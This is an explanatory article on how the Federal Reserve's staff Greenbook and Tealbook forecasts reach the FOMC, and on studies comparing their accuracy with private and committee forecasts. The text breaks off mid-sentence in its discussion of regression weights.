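# Central bank staff forecasts and how far policymakers depend on them

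## What is a staff forecast, and how does it reach the people who vote?

A staff forecast is the economic projection that a central bank's professional economists prepare for the committee that sets interest rates. The committee needs one because a rate change takes a long time to work through the economy, so members have to vote based on where they expect inflation and employment to be in a year or two. Members usually know less about the economy than the staff who brief them. If they simply accept the forecast, it is unclear how much of the decision is theirs, but departing from it is hard to justify unless they know something the staff do not. Governments that oversee an AI laboratory while relying on the laboratory's own account of its risks would face much the same problem. The US Federal Reserve is the best place to study it, because its staff have written a forecast for every regular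 meeting since the 1960s and the Fed eventually publishes them.

### The committee and the staff

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. At full strength, nineteen people take part: the seven members of the Board of Governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks. Only twelve vote. The governors and the president of the New York Fed always have a vote, and four more votes rotate each year among the other eleven presidents. Bernanke (2025), a former chair, notes in *Improving Fed communications* that the Fed calls all nineteen "participants" and only the twelve voters "members".

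Economists at the Board in Washington produce the staff forecast. The regional presidents also have their own research staffs. In *Inside the FOMC*, a 2010 speech, the Minneapolis Fed's president described combining his staff's work with what he heard from business leaders across the Upper Midwest. But the Board staff's forecast is the one that every participant receives before every regular meeting.

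The Federal Reserve's forecast document has had two names, the Greenbook and the Tealbook, and the literature uses both. According to the Fed's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, the forecast appeared in the Greenbook from 1964 to 2010, and a companion Bluebook laid out the policy options. In June 2010 the Fed merged the two into the Tealbook. Tealbook A now contains the forecast, and Tealbook B contains the policy options.

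### One meeting, from forecast to vote

The FOMC holds eight regular meetings a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)*. The December 15–16, 2020 meeting is the latest for which the forecast, the options paper and the transcript are all public.

The 157-page Book A of the Federal Reserve's *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2020) presented the staff's forecast on December 4. Spending had exceeded the staff's October projection and vaccines were close, but Covid infections were climbing fast. The staff expected GDP to stall in the first quarter of 2021 but grow 4.3 percent over the year, with growth slowing to 2.3 percent by 2023. They projected that unemployment would fall to 3.0 percent by the end of 2023, with core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) at only 1.9 percent.

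Six days later came Book B of the Federal Reserve's *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2020), with three complete draft statements for the Committee to choose from. All three kept the policy rate at 0 to ¼ percent. They differed only in what they told the public about the Fed's bond purchases:

- Alternative B promised at least $120 billion of purchases a month until the economy had made "substantial further progress" toward the Committee's goals.
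- Alternative A made the same promise and shifted the Treasury purchases toward longer maturities, which would have given the economy more support.
- Alternative C kept November's vaguer wording, "over coming months".

The staff had drafted all of the options, which covered a narrow range, but participants had raised the issue themselves by asking for firmer guidance on purchases at earlier meetings. The staff did not openly recommend an option. Their case for B sets out what policymakers "may" judge and why they "might" want such a statement.

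The Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 15–16, 2020* (2020), records how participants questioned the staff forecast. The first afternoon opened with staff briefings on financial markets and the domestic and foreign outlook, followed by questions, some of them about the forecast's weak points. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, asked why the staff expected people who had permanently lost their jobs to keep finding work at a steady rate, when that rate had kept falling well past the end of the recession after 2008. Stacey Tevlin, who answered for the domestic forecast, replied that unemployment had still been rising at that stage of the earlier episode, and that the staff did not think it was rising now. She added that this was an assumption and could be wrong.

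The economic "go-around" followed, in which each participant gives a view of the economy and the chair traditionally speaks last. In a 2010 speech that Mullan reported, Governor Elizabeth Duke described Bernanke summarizing what everybody else had said before he gave his own opinion. In December 2020 several participants used the staff forecast as a common reference point. Governor Richard Clarida quoted the staff baseline to show how quickly output would recover. Governor Randal Quarles called his own forecast "even more optimistic than the staff's".

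A second go-around, on policy, filled the next day. Daly had gone back and forth between A and B and settled on B because it left more room to adjust. Quarles also supported B, though on his forecast the Fed might begin to scale back its purchases before the end of 2021. Then the secretary called the roll on alternative B, and all ten voters said yes. (There were ten and not twelve because two governors' seats were empty.)

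### How the staff arrive at their numbers

The staff use judgment, informed by several models, to produce the forecast. The December documents give an example. Labor market data had come in better than the staff expected, so they reduced the lasting damage they had built into the forecast but did not eliminate it. Tevlin described this as taking "some signal" from the data, and the staff had to judge how much to take.

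During the pandemic, the staff had to go outside economics and estimate when vaccination would bring herd immunity. They assumed that each infected person, in a population behaving normally, would infect about 2.5 others. The textbook formula for the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/2.5, then gives 60 percent of the population. To estimate when vaccinations would reach that share, the staff made assumptions about vaccine supply, wastage and people's willingness to get the shots. Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Fed, liked this approach because anyone who disagreed with an assumption could see exactly where to change the calculation.

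Formal models supplement the baseline forecast. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017) describes how the Fed's staff use FRB/US, the Board's large statistical model of the American economy, to draw bands of likely outcomes around the Tealbook forecast. The Federal Reserve's *2020 Memos* lists separate updates to the Committee on DSGE models, which derive the path of the economy from assumptions about how households and firms behave. The Tealbook also carries alternative scenarios, which in December included a second round of severe restrictions and an early vaccine.

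### What the forecast takes as given

Every forecast rests on conditioning assumptions, which it takes as given. For the staff, the most delicate is the path of interest rates, because they cannot project inflation without one, yet the Committee is meeting to decide it. According to *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, the staff have avoided guessing which policy would best meet the Committee's goals, so as to stay out of its internal debate. They traditionally assumed a "neutral" path instead. Sometimes they held the rate unchanged, but more often they had it drift gently up or down to hint that policy would eventually have to move. In later years they have used a simple formula.

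In December 2020, the formula held the policy rate near zero until the quarter after both unemployment had fallen below 4.1 percent and four-quarter inflation had risen above 2.0 percent. After that, the rate would rise slowly. Combined with the rest of the forecast, this kept the rate near zero through the first quarter of 2025. Because the path came from a formula, it was not quite a prediction of what the Committee would do. The 2017 study found no sign that using this kind of path had made the staff forecast less accurate.

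Fiscal policy mattered more that month. The baseline assumed that Congress would pass no further stimulus, while a substantial majority of the participants assumed in their own projections that it would pass at least a modest package. Tevlin estimated that a $900 billion package would raise first-quarter growth by about 5 percentage points. The Federal Reserve staff also forecast falling share prices, because investors had priced in some chance of stimulus and, under the baseline, would be disappointed early in 2021. Congress passed a package of roughly $900 billion before the end of the month, so the accuracy of the staff's first-quarter forecast depends partly on a convention about what to assume.

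The staff generally regard their forecast as modal, meaning the most likely outcome rather than the average of all the outcomes they can imagine. In December 2020, for example, they saw the risks as tilted notably to the downside. Forecasters in that position expect their forecast to be too optimistic on average, even if each number in it is the most likely one.

### Five years of secrecy

The public sees none of this at the time. The Fed releases minutes three weeks after each meeting, and these describe the staff's outlook mostly in words, with a few numbers in recent years. The forecast, the options paper and the transcript stay confidential for about five years. The 2020 material came out on January 16, 2026, after a lag that Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) called customary.

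As of December 2026, the public record runs through the end of 2020. The papers for 2021, when inflation rose sharply, should follow in January 2027 if the Fed keeps to its usual schedule. Research on the staff forecast is therefore always at least five years behind, and usually more because analysis and publication take time.

### The participants' own forecasts

Committee participants also make forecasts, which are easy to confuse with the staff's. Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, date the first published set to July 1979. From then on, the Fed reported them to Congress each February and July as a full range and as a "central tendency" that typically dropped the three highest and three lowest figures.

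In October 2007 the Summary of Economic Projections (SEP) replaced this arrangement. Participants now submit projections for growth, unemployment and inflation four times a year. Since January 2012 the SEP has also included a chart, known as the dot plot, in which anonymous dots show where each participant thinks the policy rate should be.

The staff write one forecast that must be internally consistent, while the SEP collects up to nineteen separate forecasts. Each SEP forecast rests on its participant's own view of the right monetary policy and on other assumptions that the public never sees. The FOMC experimented with a single collective forecast in 2012 but gave up, although most other major central banks publish one. According to Bernanke, participants submit their numbers a few days before the meeting, after reading the staff forecast, and rarely change them at the meeting.

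### How to tell whether one forecast is better than another

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If the staff predict 3 percent inflation and the figure turns out to be 4, the error is +1 percentage point. A simple average of the errors can reveal bias, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers therefore usually square the errors before averaging them, which gives the mean squared error. Errors of 1, −1 and 2 points have a mean squared error of (1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2. The square root, about 1.4, is in percentage points again.

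Comparisons of forecasts depend on the horizon, the time between the forecast and the period it predicts. In the staff's fourth-quarter forecasts for 1996 to 2015, the root mean squared error for unemployment was 0.11 percentage points for the quarter in progress, 0.75 for the end of the next year and 1.45 for the year after that. The first figure is for a nowcast, an estimate of a quarter whose official data are not yet complete. A forecaster who writes a few weeks later than a rival has a real advantage in nowcasting. Comparisons also depend on which GDP figures the forecasts are judged against, because statisticians revise GDP for years. Romer and Romer use the figures published roughly three months after the quarter ended, because they consider these closest to what the forecasters were trying to predict.

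An error of 1.4 points might be good or terrible, depending on how predictable the period was. Evaluators therefore compare forecasts with a naive benchmark, which is a forecast that requires no skill, such as "inflation next year will equal inflation last year". Forecasters who cannot beat it have not improved accuracy, even if their methods are sophisticated.

Beating a rival on mean squared error still leaves a question open: does the rival know anything that the winner does not? The encompassing test addresses this. Suppose the staff say that inflation will be 3 percent and a private forecaster says 4. Call the outcome *X*, the staff forecast *S* and the private forecast *P*. Researchers take many past pairs of forecasts and run the regression

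*X* − *P* = *β*(*S* − *P*) + *e*

The left side is the private forecaster's error, the bracket is the gap between the two forecasts, and *e* is whatever neither of them foresaw. In the example the gap is 3 − 4 = −1. If *β* is 1, the best prediction is 4 − 1 = 3 percent, and a reader who has the staff forecast can ignore the private one. If *β* is 0.5, the best prediction is 3.5 percent, and each forecast deserves half the weight. If it is 0, the private forecaster's 4 percent stands. (A regression with a constant would shift all of these by a fixed amount, to correct for bias.)

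The coefficient can be 1 even when the staff's forecasts are inaccurate. Suppose the staff typically miss by 1.5 points, and the private forecast is the staff's number plus random noise of about 0.3 points. The private forecast then typically misses by 1.53 points, and a few decades of data would almost never reveal the difference. Yet *β* is exactly 1, because every departure from the staff's number was noise. So two forecasters can look equally accurate even when one adds no information to the other's forecast.

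For committee members, Romer and Romer use a looser version, *X* = *a* + *bS* + *cP* + *e*, in which *P* is now the policymakers' forecast and the two weights need not add up to one. The test is whether *c* is above zero. Members ought to do very well on it because they have already read the staff forecast. If they had absorbed everything useful in that forecast and added some knowledge of their own, *c* would be 1 and *b* would be 0. Members who copied the staff would be harder to judge, because a regression cannot separate the weights of two nearly identical forecasts.

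## Did the Federal Reserve's staff forecast better than private forecasters, and do they still?

Until the early 1990s, the Fed's staff forecast inflation better than private forecasters, whose forecasts added little to the staff's. Most of that advantage then faded. In the 1990s the staff still forecast inflation better for the current quarter and the next, but researchers could no longer find a reliable lead a year ahead, which is roughly the horizon that matters for setting interest rates. The staff's lead in forecasting economic growth was always less reliable. In some periods a simple rule of thumb did as well as private forecasters or better, so beating them was not much of an achievement.

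### The staff against private forecasters, 1965–1991

To find out whether the staff knew things that private forecasters did not, Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, took the Greenbook forecasts from November 1965 to December 1991 and compared them with three private sources:

- The Blue Chip Economic Indicators is a monthly survey of about 50 banks, corporations and consulting firms. Its forecasts start in 1980.
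- Data Resources, Inc. (DRI) was a commercial firm that produced two or three forecasts a quarter, starting in 1970.
- The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) is a quarterly survey that the Philadelphia Fed now runs. Its inflation forecasts start in 1968.

They used the median forecast from the two surveys and measured inflation by the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. Forecasts of the more familiar consumer price index began more than ten years later. Until 1983 that index also counted interest rates as a price, which would have complicated a study of monetary policy.

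Romer and Romer wanted to know whether a private forecaster could have done better by seeing the Greenbook, not who was more accurate overall. They therefore used the simple encompassing test, in which a coefficient *β* of 1 means that the private forecast adds nothing to the staff's.

For inflation four quarters ahead, *β* was 1.00 against Blue Chip, 1.53 against DRI and 1.73 against the SPF. Two quarters ahead, it was 0.97, 1.01 and 1.14. They describe the estimates beyond the current quarter as typically between 1 and 1.5, although the Blue Chip estimates are lower (0.60 for the next quarter, then 0.84 to 1.00) and a few of the others are higher. Almost all of these estimates were statistically significant. For the current quarter, *β* was lower, at about 0.6 against DRI and the SPF and 0.16 against Blue Chip, which is not statistically different from zero.

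A coefficient above 1 means that the staff's forecasts differed from the private ones in the right direction, but by too little. Suppose the SPF forecast for inflation a year ahead is 4 percent and the staff forecast is 3 percent. With *β* at 1.73, the best prediction is 4 − 1.73 = 2.27 percent. Romer and Romer drew a simpler practical conclusion, that someone with both forecasts should discard the private one and use the Fed's.

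These coefficients are from the working paper. The journal version, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000), reached the same conclusion. *Do Federal Reserve Policy Surprises Reveal Superior Information about the Economy?* (Faust, Swanson and Wright, 2004) summarizes the Romers' result as a weight of essentially one on the Fed's forecast and essentially zero on the private sector's.

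The coefficients stayed around 1 when Romer and Romer excluded October 1979 to December 1984, a period that might have produced the result by itself. In the early 1980s, the Fed under Paul Volcker was forcing inflation down with very high interest rates, and the staff correctly predicted a steep fall while private forecasters did not. Romer and Romer also compared the previous month's Greenbook with the current month's private forecast, which put the staff at a disadvantage, and the results weakened only a little.

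Another worry is that an investor could buy several private forecasts and combine them. When Romer and Romer included all three private sources at once, the Greenbook added nothing for the current quarter, but its weight was still about 0.7 for the next quarter and close to 1 for later quarters.

The staff also knew more about growth, but the pattern was less regular, with some coefficients for real GDP well below 1 and others well above it. The staff's lead in forecasting GDP was large for the current quarter, where their lead in forecasting inflation was weakest. One possible reason is that the Fed compiles the monthly index of industrial production, so the staff may have had more data.

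Private forecasters were not necessarily careless. The weights come from a regression on decades of data, and a forecaster in 1985 had neither the later data nor the recent Greenbooks. Croushore (2025) found a similar problem in judging the SPF's GDP forecasts. In hindsight, the forecasters seem to have neglected useful information about monetary policy, but he found it difficult to improve on their forecasts using only the data they had at the time.

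### How large was the lead?

Sims (2002), in *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process*, found that the Greenbook forecast deserved all the weight in a regression but was only slightly more accurate than its rivals. He extended the comparison to forecasts made between 1979 and 1995 and added two rivals to the SPF. One was the MPS model, the large statistical model of the economy that the Fed's staff ran alongside their own judgment. The other was the naive forecast that inflation would stay at its current rate.

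For inflation four quarters ahead, the root mean squared errors were 1.16 percentage points for the Greenbook, 1.24 for the Fed's own model, 1.35 for a naive forecast that inflation would not change, and 1.54 for the SPF. The SPF was less accurate than the naive forecast, although the naive forecast had some unfair help because it used the true inflation rate for the current quarter, which nobody knew at the time. There was strong evidence that the Greenbook beat the SPF but only weak evidence that it beat the Fed's model.

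The Greenbook, the staff's forecast, was only 0.08 points more accurate than the model. But when Sims regressed actual inflation on all three non-naive forecasts, the regression put essentially all the weight on the Greenbook, with a coefficient of 1.26, compared with −0.49 for the SPF and 0.04 for the model.

His explanation is that the forecasters were all looking at much the same thing. Suppose inflation has a predictable part *f* and an unpredictable part *u*, and each forecaster sees *f* with some noise *n* of their own:

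outcome = *f* + *u*

forecast = *f* + *n*

A forecaster's error is then *u* − *n*, and its variance is the variance of *u* plus the variance of *n*. Everyone suffers from the same *u*. The regression weights depend only on *n*, because they are proportional to one over its variance. (Sims's full version also allows for bias and for forecasters who over- or underreact to *f*.)

He estimated the variance of the unpredictable part at 0.95. The noise had a variance of 0.24 in the SPF, 0.34 in the model and just 0.01 in the Greenbook, so the Greenbook should get more than nine-tenths of the weight. But because most of the error was unpredictable, the total error variance was 0.96 for the Greenbook and 1.19 for the SPF, a difference of about a tenth of a point in the typical error before counting bias.

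Romer and Romer were right that the private forecast was redundant, but that does not mean the staff's forecasts were much more accurate. Other forecasters' views gave a committee member little reason to depart from the Greenbook, but the member still had good reason to expect it to be wrong.

For growth, even the modest lead in accuracy was doubtful. Four quarters ahead, Sims found typical misses of 3.02 percentage points for the Greenbook, 3.12 for the SPF and 3.24 for the model, differences small enough to be due to chance. These figures are for growth in a single quarter at an annual rate, so they are much larger than errors in forecasts of a whole year's growth.

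In *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, Faust and Wright compared Greenbook forecasts since 1979 with purely statistical ones. For each Greenbook, they assembled a large set of economic data as it stood at the time, before later revisions. For inflation, the best methods that used this large dataset beat simple ones, and the Greenbook beat them all. For GDP growth, the staff's advantage was mostly in judging the current state of the economy. Once Faust and Wright allowed for that, neither the Greenbook nor the methods that used the large dataset forecast growth much better than an equation that predicts it from its own past.

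### Why the staff knew more

Romer and Romer attributed the staff's lead to the Fed's resources, since it commits far more people and money to forecasting than even the largest commercial forecaster. They concluded that the staff were better at processing information that anyone could get. Early access to official data could not explain the lead, because the Fed sees those figures at most a few days before the public. That should help least at long horizons, where the staff's lead in forecasting inflation was largest.

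Faust and colleagues were not persuaded. They argued that the private sector as a whole spends far more on forecasting than any single firm, and that financial markets have an enormous incentive to pool what all those firms know. Fed officials also have regular chances to share their views in speeches and testimony to Congress. This is a fair objection to comparing the Fed with one firm, but it has less force against the actual results, because the Blue Chip and SPF forecasts already combined many firms' forecasts and the Greenbook still kept its weight when combined with them.

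The forecasters themselves had a different explanation. Sims interviewed staff at the Fed, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank, and asked what human experts added to formal models. The economists said that experts had a more accurate picture of the current state of the economy, but none claimed that experts understood the economy better than the models did. An expert on one sector follows data from many sources, some of it not numerical, and knows how the statistical agencies will eventually combine it into the official figures. Because most economic series change slowly, a more accurate starting point also improves the forecasts for later quarters. Several of the forecasters thought that, beyond the next quarter, the large model would extrapolate more reliably than they could.

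This nowcasting explanation fits the evidence on growth well but the older evidence on inflation badly. If the staff's lead came from a better estimate of current conditions, it should appear in the current quarter, but in Romer and Romer's regressions it was weakest then and generally grew with the horizon. In Sims's figures, the SPF was more accurate about current-quarter inflation, with a typical miss of 0.80 points against the Greenbook's 0.96, although its forecasters had a small advantage because they usually answered a little later in the quarter. The staff were more accurate only from the next quarter on, so something other than better nowcasting must have helped them.

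An obvious possible explanation for the staff's advantage is inside knowledge of policy, since they work for the people who set interest rates, and future interest rates affect future inflation. Romer and Romer gave two reasons to doubt that this explained much. First, a rate change seems to take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation, but the staff already forecast better at one or two quarters. Second, if the staff forecast higher inflation than everybody else because they knew the Committee was about to cut rates, then rate cuts should tend to follow high staff forecasts. Rate increases tended to follow them instead, as one would expect if the staff had seen inflation coming and the Committee had reacted.

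Sims was more open to the idea. He used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each of several economic series from the recent past of all of them, and added the staff's inflation forecast for the next quarter. The odds were about 5 to 2 in favor of including the forecast. When he also added the interest rate that the Fed went on to set in that quarter, the odds shifted to about 10 to 1 against including it. The Greenbook forecast seemed to be unnecessary once the next quarter's interest rate was known.

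Sims called this support for an interesting hypothesis but did not call it proof. Caution is warranted because the Committee uses the Greenbook when it sets the interest rate, so the rate already reflects some of the staff's information about inflation. The Greenbook would therefore look redundant once the equations included the interest rate, even if the staff had no inside knowledge of policy. When Sims replaced the interest rate in the equations with the next quarter's actual inflation, the odds again turned against the staff forecast, by about 4 to 1. That result fits a simpler explanation, that the staff had better near-term information about prices.

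### Do interest rate changes reveal what the staff know?

If the staff know more than the public, people outside the Fed should try to infer what they know, most obviously from interest rate decisions. Romer and Romer wanted to explain why even twenty-year bond yields tended to rise, by about a tenth of a percentage point, when the Fed raised its policy rate by one point. This was puzzling because higher interest rates should eventually reduce inflation, and lower expected inflation should reduce long-term yields. The rise makes sense if investors take the rate increase as a sign that the Fed expects higher inflation.

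Romer and Romer tested the idea in two steps, using rate changes from 1974 to 1979 and from 1984 to 1991. They first checked whether a rate increase was a sign of a high staff forecast, and found that a one-point increase went with a staff forecast of inflation about a quarter of a point above private ones for the coming year. They then checked whether private forecasters revised their own forecasts after the Fed moved. On average, private forecasters raised their inflation forecasts by about 0.15 points after a one-point increase. To avoid counting reactions to ordinary economic news, Romer and Romer controlled for how much the staff had changed their own forecast over the same period.

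The evidence for both results was weaker than the evidence that the staff knew more. Many of the individual estimates were only marginally significant, and for DRI the revisions were often in the wrong direction.

Faust and colleagues, who all worked at the Federal Reserve Board, then looked for the same effect with better data on what markets had expected. They measured the surprise in each decision from the price of federal funds futures, contracts that pay out according to the average policy rate over a month. Because interest rates themselves affect the economy, they used statistics for periods that had ended before the decision but had not yet been published. The consumer price index for May, for example, comes out in mid-June. A surprise rate increase in early June cannot change May's prices, but it could reveal that the Fed expects a high inflation figure.

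They tried this with nine major statistics from October 1988 to June 2003. The surprises helped to predict only industrial production, the one series that the Fed compiles itself, and even that result depended on a few rate changes made between scheduled meetings. Private forecasters did not act as if they had learned much either. Wrightson Associates, whose weekly newsletter forecasts all these statistics, changed its forecast of consumer prices around the time of only 8 of 58 policy announcements. It did revise its forecasts after other news, such as the monthly jobs figures, so inertia alone does not explain why it revised so rarely.

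Faust and colleagues also reproduced Romer and Romer's first step, which linked rate changes to the gap between staff and private forecasts. But the link disappeared when they started the sample in 1985 instead of 1984. In the autumn of 1984, the Fed cut its policy rate from 11.25 to 8.5 percent in under three months, while its staff were forecasting much lower inflation than private forecasters. The staff's forecast was impressive and turned out to be right, but the link is weak evidence for a general rule because it depends on that one episode.

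Bauer and Swanson (2020), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, argue that private forecasters may appear to follow the Fed because both are responding to the same public news. Others still defend the earlier view that private forecasters follow the Fed.

Faust and colleagues question what rate changes reveal, and they say explicitly that they did not test whether the staff know more. The two findings are compatible. If the staff knew more and rate changes revealed little of it, the Committee's members had information that outsiders could not easily reconstruct.

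### What happened after 1991

After the Greenbooks for the 1990s became public, D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, tested whether the staff's lead had lasted. They split forecasts from the end of 1974 to the end of 2001 into two periods, divided at the end of 1991, where Romer and Romer's data had stopped. In each period they regressed the outcome on the staff forecast and the SPF forecast together.

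For inflation a year ahead, the weight on the staff forecast fell from 1.57 in the first period to 0.28 in the second, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The SPF's weight in the second period, 0.34, was not distinguishable from zero either. The staff kept their lead at short horizons, with statistically significant weights of 0.71 for the current quarter and 0.75 for the next.

The weight on the staff's forecast of growth a year ahead fell from 0.76 to −0.97. Taken literally, a negative weight means that growth tended to turn out lower when the staff became more optimistic and the SPF did not. Forty quarters of data are probably too few to support that conclusion, but the result gives no sign that the staff forecast growth better than the SPF.

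The results for current-quarter growth are mixed. D'Agostino and Whelan conclude that the staff remained more accurate only for inflation, and the staff and the SPF were indeed almost equally accurate on current-quarter growth. But in the regression the staff forecast still had a weight of 0.86 and the SPF forecast had no detectable weight, so the staff still had information that the private forecasters lacked.

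To check that their result did not depend on splitting the data at 1991, D'Agostino and Whelan repeated the regressions on every ten-year window. The staff's advantage in forecasting a year ahead declined steadily in windows centered after the early 1990s. This was because the estimated weights fell, while their precision hardly changed. Neighboring windows share most of their data, so the steady decline is less independent confirmation than it seems.

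This pattern does not fit well with the view that the staff led because they had more resources. The staff were still large and specialized in the 1990s, and they still led where attention to detail helps. The Fed's price forecasters tracked details such as changes in state sales taxes and discounts on new cars, which move inflation for a month or two. Whelan disclosed in the paper that he had been one of those forecasters. If the number of staff had also produced the lead in forecasts a year ahead, that lead should have survived too.

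D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that the staff had lost an advantage over outsiders. Before the 1990s, people inside the Fed may have had a better sense of how much inflation the Committee would tolerate. The Fed then raised rates in the late 1980s, accepted a recession in 1990–91, and brought inflation down further. After that, there was much less doubt about its commitment to low inflation. It also became more open, announcing its rate changes from February 1994 and, in later years, explaining its view of the economy after meetings. Private forecasters could now take the Fed's intentions into account in their own forecasts.

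Romer and Romer had argued that the staff's lead did not come from inside knowledge of the Committee's next few rate decisions, but knowing how much inflation the Committee will tolerate is different. That knowledge would help most at long horizons, where the staff's early lead was largest and where it later vanished. It would also help explain why the staff foresaw the fall in inflation under Volcker when others did not. The evidence is still circumstantial, because the Fed became more credible and more open in the same decade that the whole economy became calmer. But this explanation fits the timing better than the size of the staff does.

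| Study | Forecasts from | Rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer and Romer | 1965–1991 | Blue Chip, DRI, SPF | Inflation: private forecasts add little to the staff's beyond the current quarter. Growth: the staff also know more, less consistently |
| Sims | 1979–1995 | SPF, the Fed's MPS model, no change | Inflation: the staff clearly beat the SPF and perhaps the model. Growth: no clear winner among the staff, SPF and model |
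| Faust and Wright | 1979 onward | Statistical methods using data available at the time | Inflation: the staff win. Growth: little lead beyond judging the current state |
| D'Agostino and Whelan | 1974–1991 | SPF, naive forecasts | Inflation: the staff lead a year ahead |
| D'Agostino and Whelan | 1992–2001 | SPF, naive forecasts | Inflation: the staff lead only at short horizons. Growth a year ahead: the staff do worse than a simple average |

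Studies now usually find that the Greenbook is about as accurate as the private consensus, though the ranking depends on the years covered. The inflation of 2021 would be an especially interesting test because it was the first large surge since the period when the staff built their reputation, but the Tealbooks for that year are still secret.

### How wrong is a typical forecast?

The staff's lead shrank while their forecasts were getting more accurate. From the mid-1980s the American economy went through a long calm stretch that economists call the Great Moderation, and everybody's errors fell. D'Agostino and Whelan report mean squared errors, and taking square roots gives the typical miss in percentage points for inflation a year ahead:

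- The staff's typical miss fell from about 1.6 points in 1974–1991 to 0.8 in 1992–2001.
- The SPF's fell from about 2.0 to 1.0.
- A naive forecast, which assumed that inflation would equal its average over the past four quarters, improved from about 2.6 to just under 1.0.

In the 1990s, a forecast that inflation would stay at last year's rate would have produced smaller errors than the Fed's staff had made in the 1970s and 1980s. The staff's forecasts in the 1990s were slightly more accurate than this naive forecast, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The Survey of Professional Forecasters was slightly less accurate than the naive forecast.

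The staff's typical error in the later period was also smaller than the SPF's, even though the staff's forecasts had no significant weight in the regression. Both results can hold because the regression corrects for bias, so a forecaster who is always half a point too high can still be as informative as one who is not.

The record on growth is worse. Here the naive forecast was that the economy would grow at its historical average rate. Between 1992 and 2001, this was more accurate than the staff's forecasts at every horizon beyond the current quarter. Four quarters ahead, the staff's mean squared error was 29 percent larger than the naive forecast's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The SPF was also less accurate than the naive forecast, though by a smaller margin, and did no better than it even for the next quarter.

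The reason is that the calmer economy had become harder to predict in another sense. If each quarter's inflation is a multiple *ρ* of the previous quarter's plus a random shock,

*y*ₜ = *ρy*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ,

then the share of its variation that the previous quarter can explain is *ρ*². D'Agostino and Whelan estimate that *ρ* for inflation fell from 0.84 in the first period to 0.32 in the second, so the predictable share went from about 71 percent to 10 percent. For growth, *ρ* fell from 0.27 to 0.12, and the predictable share from about 7 percent to 1 percent. There was less variation in the 1990s, and most of what remained was news that no forecaster could have had.

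Last year's inflation rate is a poor substitute for the Fed staff's forecasts when inflation changes direction. The economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian had reported that the Greenbook did no better than a naive forecast equal to average inflation over the previous four quarters. Sims traced their result to the years they had chosen, 1984 to 1999, when inflation was very stable. He confirmed that the naive forecast roughly matched the Greenbook from 1984 to 1995. When he added the years from 1979 to 1983, in which inflation rose and then fell steeply, the naive forecast did much worse than the Greenbook, because an average of the past year is always late to reflect a turn.

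A naive forecast does best when inflation is steady, which is also when a committee least needs advice. The staff showed the most skill when inflation was changing quickly, but there have been few such years, and most were long ago.

At longer horizons, the errors are large enough to change a decision. The staff's unemployment forecasts for two years ahead typically miss by almost one and a half percentage points, which can be the difference between an economy that needs lower interest rates and one that needs higher ones.

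## Do committee members improve on the staff's forecast?

Committee members read the staff forecast before they write their own, so they could match its accuracy by copying it. Yet between 1979 and 2001 their inflation forecasts were less accurate than the staff's, and there is no sign that they added any information to the staff's. Members did better on growth, especially after 1991. From 2007 to 2017, the two sets of forecasts were so close that it made little difference which one a reader used.

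### Members against staff, 1979–2001

In *The FOMC versus the Staff*, Romer and Romer used the forecasts that members prepared for the Fed's reports to Congress. Each February the members forecast the current year, and each July they forecast both the current year and the next. This gave 68 forecasts for each of inflation, unemployment and growth from July 1979 to July 2001. Because the Fed published only ranges at the time, Romer and Romer usually took the midpoint of the central tendency as the Committee's forecast.

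Members had advantages over the staff. The staff finished the Greenbook about a week before the meeting, and members had it when they prepared their own forecasts. They then heard the other members' views and had about a week after the meeting to revise, so they could use up to two weeks of data that the staff had not seen. They were also freer than the staff to choose their assumptions about future interest rates.

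Romer and Romer then ran their regression, *X* = *a* + *bS* + *cP* + *e*, in which the Committee's weight *c* would be 1 if members had made full use of the staff forecast. These are the results, with standard errors in parentheses:

| | Weight on staff | Weight on Committee | Staff's mean squared error | Committee's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 (0.39) | −0.10 (0.37) | 0.71 | 0.89 |
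| Unemployment | 0.97 (0.38) | −0.03 (0.40) | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Growth | 0.25 (0.49) | 0.63 (0.52) | 2.10 | 1.99 |

When the staff's and the Committee's forecasts are combined to predict inflation or unemployment, essentially all the weight goes to the staff's. Suppose both forecast 3 percent inflation. The equation, which has a constant of −0.20, then predicts 2.80 percent. If the Committee instead forecasts 3.5 percent, the prediction hardly changes, falling to 2.75 percent.

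Romer and Romer concluded that members' efforts to add information were counterproductive, since they could have matched the staff's accuracy by copying its forecasts. The accuracy figures support this for inflation. The root mean squared error was 0.84 percentage points for the staff and 0.94 for the Committee, a small difference but one very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups forecast too much inflation on average, the staff by 0.25 points and the Committee by 0.38, and this difference in bias accounts for a little under half of the gap in mean squared error. For unemployment and growth, the differences in accuracy are too small to support any conclusion.

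The results also changed over time. Romer and Romer split the forecasts at 1991, partly because the Committee had come to include more economists and professional forecasters. The Committee's weight for growth went from −0.03 in the first half to 1.74 in the second, while the staff's went from 0.86 to −0.81. For unemployment, the Committee's weight rose from −0.66 to 0.35, although neither figure is statistically significant. The Committee's weight for inflation was below zero in both halves.

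Members may have become better at forecasting growth, but the staff's growth forecasts had also become easier to beat. In the 1990s, the economy's historical average growth rate was a more accurate forecast for the year ahead than the staff's.

### Why the weights are so imprecise

Members who copied the staff exactly would give researchers nothing to test, and in practice they came close. The regression equation is easier to interpret when rearranged as

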